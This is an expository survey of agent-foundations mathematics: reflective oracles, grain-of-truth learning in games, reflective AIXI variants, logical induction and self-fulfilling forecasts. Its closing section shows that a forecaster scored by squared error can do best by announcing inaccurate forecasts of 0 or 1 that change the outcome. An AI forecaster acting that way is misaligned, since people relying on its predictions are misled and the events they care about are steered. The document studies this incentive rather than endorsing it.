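The machine E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare each one in turn with the best so far.

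This agent avoids the five-and-ten problem because it never reasons from the premise that it takes an action. It replaces its own output in the simulated environment and evaluates the result, as in causal decision theory. However, someone has to supply W(a), which specifies where the agent's output is in the environment and what would change with it.

The environment may contain other agents of the same kind. Ann's E then runs a simulation that includes Bob's program, which asks the oracle about Bob's E, which simulates Ann. This does not go on forever, because asking the oracle takes one step. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the two reflective conditions for the agents' questions. In an equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected utility, and the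 conditions restrict the oracle's answers in the same way. In matching pennies, the oracle must answer each player's question yes or no with probability 1/2 each, and these answers are the players' only source of randomness.

Unlike FairBot, these agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma even against exact copies of themselves. W(a) changes one agent's move but not the other's, so defecting always looks better.

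### The grain of truth problem

So far each agent has known the other agents' programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who must learn how their opponents behave in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with a prior over the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

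The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. A small set is easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let the policy gₜ cooperate until round t or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The set consists of these policies and one that never defects first. A player who expects an opponent from this set does best to cooperate until defection seems near and then defect for good, which is also a policy in the set. If tit for tat is added, the set no longer works, because the best response to the new beliefs can lie outside it. A Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than the things it predicts, so a set of agents that all predict each other seems impossible.

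The difficulty arises even without a game, in Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by averaging the predictions of all programs, with greater weight for shorter ones. Some programs stop producing output, so their probabilities add up to less than 1, and so do the averaged probabilities. No program can compute the resulting predictions. They are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value but cannot determine how close each guess is. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, observes that the same problem occurs with any deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class is again beyond what the oracle can compute.

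### A predictor inside its own class

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch by completing every program to a proper probability distribution. Listing all programs that can consult the oracle therefore lists all the hypotheses, without finding out which programs halt. Fallenstein's *Multibit* post defines the predictor as a program that picks a random program, favouring short ones, and runs it. The oracle then supplies probabilities for the predictor's output, even if the chosen program never halts.

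This works if the predictor can sample programs according to the intended weights. The usual Solomonoff weight of a hypothesis is 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description in bits. Programs can only approximate this weight from below. A comment under *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that the definition in a 2015 paper, which uses rejection sampling, therefore does not cover these weights.

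Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a construction that does. Write ν(x) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to a sequence starting with x, and w(ν) for its weight. The predictor Q should give the next symbol a the probability

Σ w(ν) ν(xa) / ξ(x),

where ξ(x) is the completed probability that Q itself gives to x. Q can approximate the sum from below. If it could also only approximate the denominator from below, the fraction could be off in either direction. But Q has its own source code, by Kleene's theorem, so it can ask the oracle about ξ(x) and get an answer to any accuracy. Since x is shorter than xa, the definition is not circular.

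Completing Q can only raise the probability of each symbol, so ξ(xa) is at least ξ(x) times the fraction. This gives

ξ(xa) ≥ Σ w(ν) ν(xa) ≥ w(ν) ν(xa)

for every hypothesis ν. The predictor therefore belongs to the class and never falls behind any member by more than a constant factor.

Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn part of a pattern. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule at all and need not be computable. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the ordinary, defective Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn even this, although a normalised version succeeds. In the reflective setting, let ν predict the even bits by the rule and copy the forecasts of ξ for the odd ones. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so ν is in the class. On odd bits ν and ξ agree, and on even bits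 ν gives the correct bit probability 1. Dominance then bounds the total loss of ξ on the even bits:

Σ log₂ (1/ξ(correct bit)) ≤ K + C,

where K is the length of the rule's shortest description relative to ξ and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, the predictor could give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. Since the sum is finite, its probability for the correct even bit tends to 1, whatever the odd bits do.

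Kusum also constructs a predictor that competes with exactly the hypotheses a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends this from prediction to action. Its agents resemble AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that maximises expected reward under a prior like Solomonoff's. Ordinary AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it never considers an environment that contains another AIXI. The reflective version considers every environment that a program with the oracle can produce.

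The remaining step is to show that the best policy also belongs to the class. With the oracle, a program can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy by planning far enough ahead, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. Estimates cannot settle an exact tie, so the agent again asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₀ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₀ are the values of the two actions. In a tie, either answer leads to an optimal action. So each agent gives positive probability to an environment that contains other reflective Bayesian agents.

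That does not guarantee good play when the agents start without knowing the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with repeated matching pennies. The first player, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads and wins a third of the time. Both could do better by changing. But suppose that, under its prior, each player is almost certain that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. Each routine keeps yielding some reward, so neither player tests this belief. Both priors contain a grain of truth, and the players correctly predict what happens as long as they keep to their routines.

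Thompson sampling provides the missing exploration. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment over a suitable period, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this in an unknown computable game, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each agent is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. The result covers only situations that arise in play, because agents that have to learn get no evidence about what follows moves that nobody makes. Agents that know each other's policies can play well even after such moves. Wyeth and colleagues add that the draw can fail with the usual Solomonoff weights. The weights on environments must sum to 1, and a program with access to the oracle must be able to compute them to any accuracy.

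Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, also say that it did not correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In that problem, the players know the payoffs, see each other's moves and play best responses without deliberate exploration. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing class of policies and a single policy that dominates it, as ξ dominates the hypotheses above. If every player uses this policy to model the others, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Contrary to the 2016 paper, the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. A published correction removes the words "with O-access" from the proof of Theorem 45, an appendix result about sampling from probabilities that a program can only approximate from below.

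Earlier theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. John Nachbar showed that players cannot both learn to predict each other and have good responses available if their set of policies meets certain conditions. One condition is that for every random policy, the set contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the random one takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this condition because it contains a policy that, in round t, uses the oracle to predict what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is some program on the list, so in the round with that program's number, it takes an action that this policy never takes.

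Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if small random real numbers are added to the payoffs, players are almost never exactly indifferent and so never randomise. In matching pennies, they must then mispredict each other or miss an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class is countable, so it cannot include shifts by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also sets the completed probabilities of programs that may never halt. These probabilities enter every player's beliefs, so the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

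### Agents that predict their own actions

A planning agent like AIXI assumes that it will act optimally later. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns to predict its own behaviour and picks the action that would be best if its later actions followed this prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that the resulting policy belonged to the set of policies the agent considers, but gave no set for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the reflective class.

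Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and its learning process, and they predict their own actions together with their observations. The paper uses reflective oracles so that these beliefs contain a grain of truth while still covering every computable universe.

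With a joint model, an agent's own action can be evidence about other agents. If Ann believes that Bob runs a program similar to hers, her cooperating is evidence to her that he will cooperate too. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which favours the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Two identical agents that recognise their similarity can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect. An early attempt to build an updateless agent on a reflective oracle handled only exact copies, and *Forum Digest* describes the attempt as unsatisfactory.

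In Meulemans and colleagues' work, the belief in similarity follows from the prior. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a Solomonoff prior assigns it a higher probability. They prove that, with a grain of truth, their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This is a weaker guarantee than a best response to the facts, because an agent that never defects may get little evidence about what would happen if it did.

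### Who chooses the equilibrium

The oracle's choice among fixed points affects which equilibrium the agents play. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Nash's coordination game has two good equilibria and a bad one, in which both players toss a fair coin. Some reflective oracle leads the agents to the bad one, even though each maximises its expected utility given what the other does. The theory explains why agents of this kind end up in an equilibrium, but whether it is a good or a bad one depends on the oracle, which is not part of either agent's design.

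The agents must also share the same oracle. If Ann's oracle described one equilibrium and Bob's described another, each could respond perfectly to a wrong prediction. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see what could justify it for players in general. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. They expect convergence to hold even if the real environment never consults an oracle, provided that environment belongs to the class. They also speculate that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle.

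This limits how far the convergence theorems apply to unrelated agents. The theorems show that mutual learning is consistent, which the impossibility results had put in doubt. But agents without a common oracle would first have to agree on answers to infinitely many questions.

### How far a computer can get

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose one could calculate O(M, p) to within 1/3. Then a program T could estimate O(T, 1/2) without consulting the oracle, and output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T is deterministic, so O(T, 1/2) must be exactly 0 or 1. The estimate is accurate enough to tell which, and T then outputs the other value, which is a contradiction. In a comment under *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, one researcher reports writing reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI in the programming language Haskell. The code passes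 the compiler's type checks, but it needs an exact oracle, which no computer can supply.

Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, using an algorithm that searches through partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle answers the first k questions on a list, with probabilities that are multiples of 2 to the power −k. To test it, the algorithm runs the programs in those questions for k steps with these answers and checks whether either reflective condition fails. If neither fails, it adds another question and refines the earlier answers by one binary digit. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries a different partial oracle.

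Each level has finitely many options, and the search can always continue along some branch because a reflective oracle exists. So the algorithm returns to each level only finitely many times, and the sequence of partial oracles converges to a reflective oracle. For any computable game, the agents' equilibrium policies are therefore limit-computable too. The search order determines which oracle the algorithm reaches, so it may also determine which equilibrium the agents play.

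It follows that a reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. If some program could decide halting using any reflective oracle, it could do so using the limit-computable one. A program with a halting oracle can calculate a limit-computable quantity to any accuracy, so programs could calculate the reflective oracle's answer about themselves to within 1/3 and contradict it as before.

The consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named, gives a simpler picture of this intermediate strength. The task is to answer true or false when given a program that outputs true, outputs false or never halts. The answer must match the program's output if there is one, and otherwise either answer is acceptable. A reflective oracle with threshold 1/2 does this for deterministic programs, if we store its first answer in case it randomises. No ordinary program solves the problem, yet it is strictly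 easier than the halting problem.

To see why, suppose some program could recover a halting oracle from any consistent set of guesses. Then we could rewrite any program P that uses a halting oracle to use guesses instead. The new program would halt for all consistent guesses exactly when P halts. If a program halts for all consistent guesses, a finite proof shows this, and a halting oracle can tell whether a search for such a proof ever succeeds. A halting oracle could therefore decide whether P halts, which Turing's diagonal argument rules out because P can be any program that uses a halting oracle.

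Another way to weaken the oracle is to require correct answers only about fast programs. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* first considers an oracle whose questions include a number n, and which must be right about programs that run in time polynomial in n. This requirement is too strong. A program could simulate a very long computation for n steps and, if it had not finished, ask the oracle what the same program would output given 2ⁿ. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n digits, but it gives the program exponentially more time. A few such questions, each made within the last, would reveal the result of any computation that halts.

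The post therefore requires that time limits never grow along a chain of questions. Only finitely many questions then fit within the limit, so an equilibrium among the answers exists and a computer can find it. The oracle remains powerful. A program can run a long computation that needs little memory by splitting it into a chain of questions, each of which runs a few steps and passes the intermediate state to the next. It can also solve a search problem by asking whether a random guess succeeds with more than some tiny probability. According to the post, such an oracle should be able to support a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on time and program length, but the post does not construct one. A commenter expected the existence proof to work but did not yet consider it rigorous.

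## Logical induction: prices that no trader can exploit

Logical inductors are computable, unlike reflective oracles and the self-describing probabilities of Christiano and his coauthors. They too assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, but most of their guarantees hold only approximately or in the limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduced them to solve the older problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

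Suppose we know that a program prints the 87,653rd digit of π, but haven't worked out the digit. We can reduce this uncertainty by calculating, but not by observing the world. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7, since a provable statement follows from anything. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

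The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks these laws a set of bets that is certain to lose the buyer money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can do the same to anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but restrict the bookmaker to strategies that a fast program can produce.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to the statements that an agent like FairBot can't settle within its budget.

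### Shares and traders

A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n the inductor sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and we read the price as a probability. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, and a negative number means selling. Each number is given by a formula in the prices up to and including day n's, and it must vary continuously with those prices. For example, a trader can buy Pₙ(¬¬φ) − Pₙ(φ) shares of φ and sell the same number of shares of ¬¬φ. It profits from any difference between the two prices, whether or not φ is true.

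We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published by then true. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken together over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem prover publishes the sentence, the trader might lose everything it has paid. Afterwards every share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that the theorem prover will never settle. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are together worth at least $10 once the theorem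 prover publishes "φ or ψ".

### Setting the day's prices

The trades depend on today's prices, but the inductor must choose prices that already take the trades into account. Suppose there is only one trader. Its strategy for today mentions a finite set S of sentences, and their prices form a point V in the cube [0, 1]^S. All other sentences get price 0. Let T_φ(V) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys at prices V, and define a map F from the cube to itself by

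F(V)_φ = max(0, min(1, V_φ + T_φ(V))).

This map raises the price of anything the trader would buy, lowers the price of anything it would sell, and clips the result to [0, 1]. It adds a quantity of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, but only its fixed points matter. The cube is compact and convex, and F is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so by Brouwer's theorem some V satisfies F(V) = V.

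If the trader buys φ at these prices, V_φ must be 1, because otherwise F would raise it. If the trader sells φ, V_φ must be 0. The trader therefore buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. Let W_φ be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The trader's gain is

Σ T_φ(V) · (W_φ − V_φ).

No term in this sum is positive, because the second factor is at most 0 when the trader buys and at least 0 when it sells. So the trade makes no profit under any assignment of truth values, including inconsistent ones.

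Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, which may have irrational coordinates, so the inductor looks for rational prices at which the trade on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ. The largest possible gain is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions of V, one for each assignment of truth values to S. This maximum is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some neighbourhood, which contains rational points. The inductor can test the rational price lists one by one against every assignment, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search ends. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it does not exploit the market.

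The next table shows three traders who each trade a single sentence at price p:

| Shares bought at price p | F(p) | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 2(0.6 − p) | 1.2 − p, cut to [0, 1] | 0.6 |
| 1 at any price | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, −1 otherwise | 1 if p is below 0.5, 0 otherwise | none |

The trader in the first row buys below 0.6, sells above it, and does nothing at 0.6. Applying F repeatedly does not lead to 0.6, for the same reason as with the swap p → 1 − p.

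In the second row, the trader pays $1 for its share, so it breaks even if the sentence is true and loses $1 if it is false. On day 3, a gain of up to 1/8 is acceptable, so a price of 7/8 would be high enough.

The strategy in the third row is discontinuous, and no price works even approximately. Below 0.5 the trader buys and gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true. From 0.5 upwards it sells and gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false. If the sentence is equivalent to "my price today is below 0.5", the trader profits at any price. Suppose instead that the trader buys one share at prices up to 0.49, sells one from 0.51, and changes its order steadily in between. It then does not trade at 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point.

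Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see the prices. They also suggest variants that use the remedies described earlier for a program that reads a prediction of its own output. Traders could submit set-valued strategies, as in Kakutani's theorem, or see only random truth values drawn according to the prices.

Some strategies have several fixed points. If a trader buys p − 0.5 shares, then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, and the price depends on which one the search finds first. A trader might use this strategy on a sentence equivalent to "my price today is above 0.5". With self-describing probabilities, the corresponding sentence can also have probability 0, 0.5 or 1.

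### Combining all traders

The inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, but the fixed point argument applies to only one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine all efficient traders into one trader, called the trading firm.

We first need a list of all efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy within the time its polynomial allows, it makes no trade that day.

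A trader that makes reckless bets could wipe out the gains of the others. To prevent this, the firm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. It scales down each copy's trades so that the copy cannot lose more than b under any assignment that is still possible. The scaling factor is continuous in the prices. If a trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly like the original.

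The firm multiplies the trades of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up. The total possible loss is at most

Σ 2^(−k−b) · b = 2,

where the sum runs over all k and b from 1 upwards. If one of the copies exploits the market, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on the others. The sum is infinite, but the firm can compute it. Trader k starts on day k, and the inductor can calculate a bound on what each trader could have lost so far, so larger budgets make no difference.

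On day n, the firm computes its strategy from the earlier prices, and the inductor then finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm never gains more than $1 in total, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### Learning ahead of proof

We can prove many properties of the prices by describing a trader that would exploit the market if the property failed. One such property is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents a share each time. The trader would have to limit how many shares it held. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, it could profit from every round, but this would not count as exploiting the market because its possible losses would have no bound. In the limit,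 the prices form a coherent probability assignment, in which every theorem has probability 1.

The inductor can also assign high prices to theorems long before their proofs appear. If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For instance, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA may be unable to prove this in general, even though it can prove it for each input n by running the program. The price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still tends to 1, perhaps long before anyone could finish the run. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying these shares at low prices and profit when the proofs appeared. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" on day n tends to 0.1.

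If PA doesn't refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0. Otherwise a trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and own more and more shares, all of which might still pay out. The limiting price of a sentence that PA doesn't prove is below 1, by the same argument with selling in place of buying.

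As a result, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. But the price of "PA is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. The limiting prices therefore violate the Gaifman condition, as the assignment of Christiano and his coauthors does. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both satisfy that condition and be coherent in the limit.

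### Prices of sentences about prices

The inductor is a program, so PA can describe its prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, … again be a sequence of sentences generated by a fast program. On day n, the inductor assigns a price to the claim that a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b. This price is close to 1 if Pₙ(φₙ) lies inside the interval by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it lies outside by more than that margin. The margin and the price's distance from 1 or 0 both shrink to zero as n grows. This is an approximate form of the reflection principle for self-describing probabilities.

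The margins matter for liar sentences. For each n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8". Then Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8. If the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on all of them and a trader could profit by buying. If it were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on all of them and a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works with any positive margin in place of 0.01.

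The price of such a sentence differs from 0.8 by an ordinary number that tends to zero, rather than by an infinitesimal as in the self-describing assignment. Once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate Pₙ(χₙ) and see whether χₙ was true, but no efficient trader can reliably tell on the day itself. To these traders, the price appears to have an 80% chance of being just below 0.8 and a 20% chance of being just above.

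The inductor's current prices also agree with its predictions of its later prices. The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the inductor's day-n expectation of the price of φₙ on a later day f(n) tends to zero as n grows. So once the inductor has learned the pattern, it won't give a sentence a low price today while predicting a high price for it tomorrow.

A further result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, says roughly that

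Pₙ(φ, given that the later price of φ is above p) ≥ p, approximately.

For example, suppose the inductor currently gives φ a low probability. Its probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%, is already about 95% or more. PA cannot prove that its own future proofs are similarly trustworthy because of the Löbian obstacle.

The formula, taken literally, fails for liar sentences. Let φ be equivalent to the statement that φ's later price is below 0.5. If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so its probability on that assumption should be 0. The exact theorem therefore replaces the condition with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. The probability of φ is about 0.5 on the assumption that its later price is extremely close to 0.5. The inductor can thus treat its later prices as reliable in general and still account for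 their being wrong about a paradox.

### Speed and decisions

The algorithm finds patterns by trying every possible trader, and it is far too slow to use. Its exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and searches for prices. Some of this slowness is unavoidable. If a fast program could compute the price of χₙ on day n, a trader could run that program in advance, buy one share if the price was going to be below 0.8, and sell one otherwise. The trader would win every bet, and its order would be a fixed number, which is trivially continuous in the prices. So no logical inductor over PA can compute its prices as quickly as its traders compute their strategies.

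There is also no computable bound on how quickly prices converge. Suppose that for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, we could compute a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether PA proves a given sentence φ by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number b and a day after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If PA proves φ, only the first search can succeed. If it doesn't, the limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA, so f is not computable.

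*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no effective estimates of how much computation a particular task needs.

An agent that used a logical inductor to make decisions would face further problems. The algorithm has no way to direct the inductor's computation towards the particular question the agent needs answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The agent would also need to know what would happen if it took an action that it will not take.

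The usual way to estimate this is to divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, which gives a conditional price for φ. This works well if ψ is consistent with PA, since the conditional prices then form a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. On any given day, though, the ratio can exceed 100%. If the inductor hasn't yet learned how the sentences are related, it might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01. The ratio would then be 1,200%, which the definition caps at 100%.

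If PA refutes ψ, both prices tend to zero and their ratio is not guaranteed to be reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues ask, as an example, what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician could give a sensible answer, but after the proof, logic alone allows any answer. An agent that always takes the five in the five-and-ten problem could have the same trouble with the sentence "I take the ten". Traders could not profit by correcting a low estimate for the ten, because shares in "I take the ten and get 10" would never pay out.

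### Learning from the actions an agent takes

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to decisions. The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and in each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it.

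The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. Over these tests, the total reward minus the total promised must fall without limit.

So the agent can ignore an attractive promise only if it has evidence that the hypothesis doesn't keep its promises.

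Suppose that in round t the agent can take a known amount xₜ or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly xₜ. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. A second hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the bet pays more than this on average, so the estimate must also approach at least 1/2. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn the larger of the two amounts. It therefore learns to bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and to take the known amount when it is above.

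The theory also handles a choice that refers to the agent itself. Option A is worth 1/2. Option B is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can both know its own choice in advance and always take the better option, because such an agent would be like the program that does the opposite of whatever prediction it reads.

When an inductive agent chooses A, it never sees what reward B would have given. Whenever it chooses B, it gets 0. The hypothesis that recommends A and promises 1/2 always keeps its promise, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average in the long run, which requires choosing A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. If some hypothesis keeps promising 1 for B, the agent must still test B infinitely often, but the tests can become increasingly rare.

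The two conditions don't require a fixed point theorem. Logical induction needs one because a trader's order depends on today's prices, which in turn depend on the order. Here, a hypothesis's promise doesn't depend on the agent's estimate for the same round, so there is no circularity. Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet the conditions. Like logical induction, their theory gives guarantees only in the long run, and it can't be used to set odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. It is also narrower in one respect, because the agent learns to maximise only the current round's reward and ignores how its choices affect later rounds.

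Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can converge to any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, that guarantee is 1. The agents can therefore learn to cooperate and get 2 each, but they can also learn a pattern in which each exploits the other in half of the rounds, for an average of 1.5.

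## Predictions and choices that change what they are about

When a logical inductor prices a sentence about that same price, the price helps determine whether the sentence is true. A forecast of an ordinary event can also affect whether the event happens if people read the forecast and act on it. If f(p) is the true probability of the event after a forecaster announces p, then an accurate forecast is a fixed point of f.

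Suppose a project goes ahead if at least two of three investors back it, and each investor independently does so with a probability equal to the forecast. The probability that the project goes ahead is then

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which equals p when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. All three forecasts are accurate, but they respond differently to small errors. If the forecaster announces 0.4, the true probability is about 0.35. Correcting the forecast to 0.35 lowers the true probability to 0.28, and further corrections give 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. Starting from 0.6, the forecasts rise towards 1 in the same way. The fixed points 0 and 1 are therefore stable. The fixed point 1/2 is unstable because f has slope 1.5 there, so each correction makes a small error about half as large again.

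As in Heitzig's example of the founder, accuracy alone doesn't determine what happens. If the forecaster keeps correcting a first guess, the outcome depends on that guess. If it looks for fixed points directly, it can choose any of them. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* wrote that a forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. One of the researchers agreed in reply that the term fits best when there are at least two fixed points, and thought a unique fixed point is probably safer.

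### Scores that reward inaccurate forecasts

Now let f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, whose only fixed point is 0.5. Each correction leaves 60% of the previous error, so, by Banach's theorem, repeated correction converges to 0.5 from any starting point.

Suppose instead that the forecaster tries to minimise expected squared error. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When forecasts cannot affect events, the expected loss is lowest if the forecaster announces the probability it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy in this sense. Here, however, the expected loss is

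f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

The expected squared error is 0.25 at the fixed point and 0.2 at 0 and at 1. The accurate forecast has the worst expected score. The forecaster does best by announcing either 0, which makes the true probability 0.2, or 1, which makes it 0.8.

We can see why by writing the same loss as

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. For a forecast of 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25. For a forecast of 0, they are 0.04 and 0.16, so the forecaster accepts some inaccuracy in return for an event that is easier to predict.

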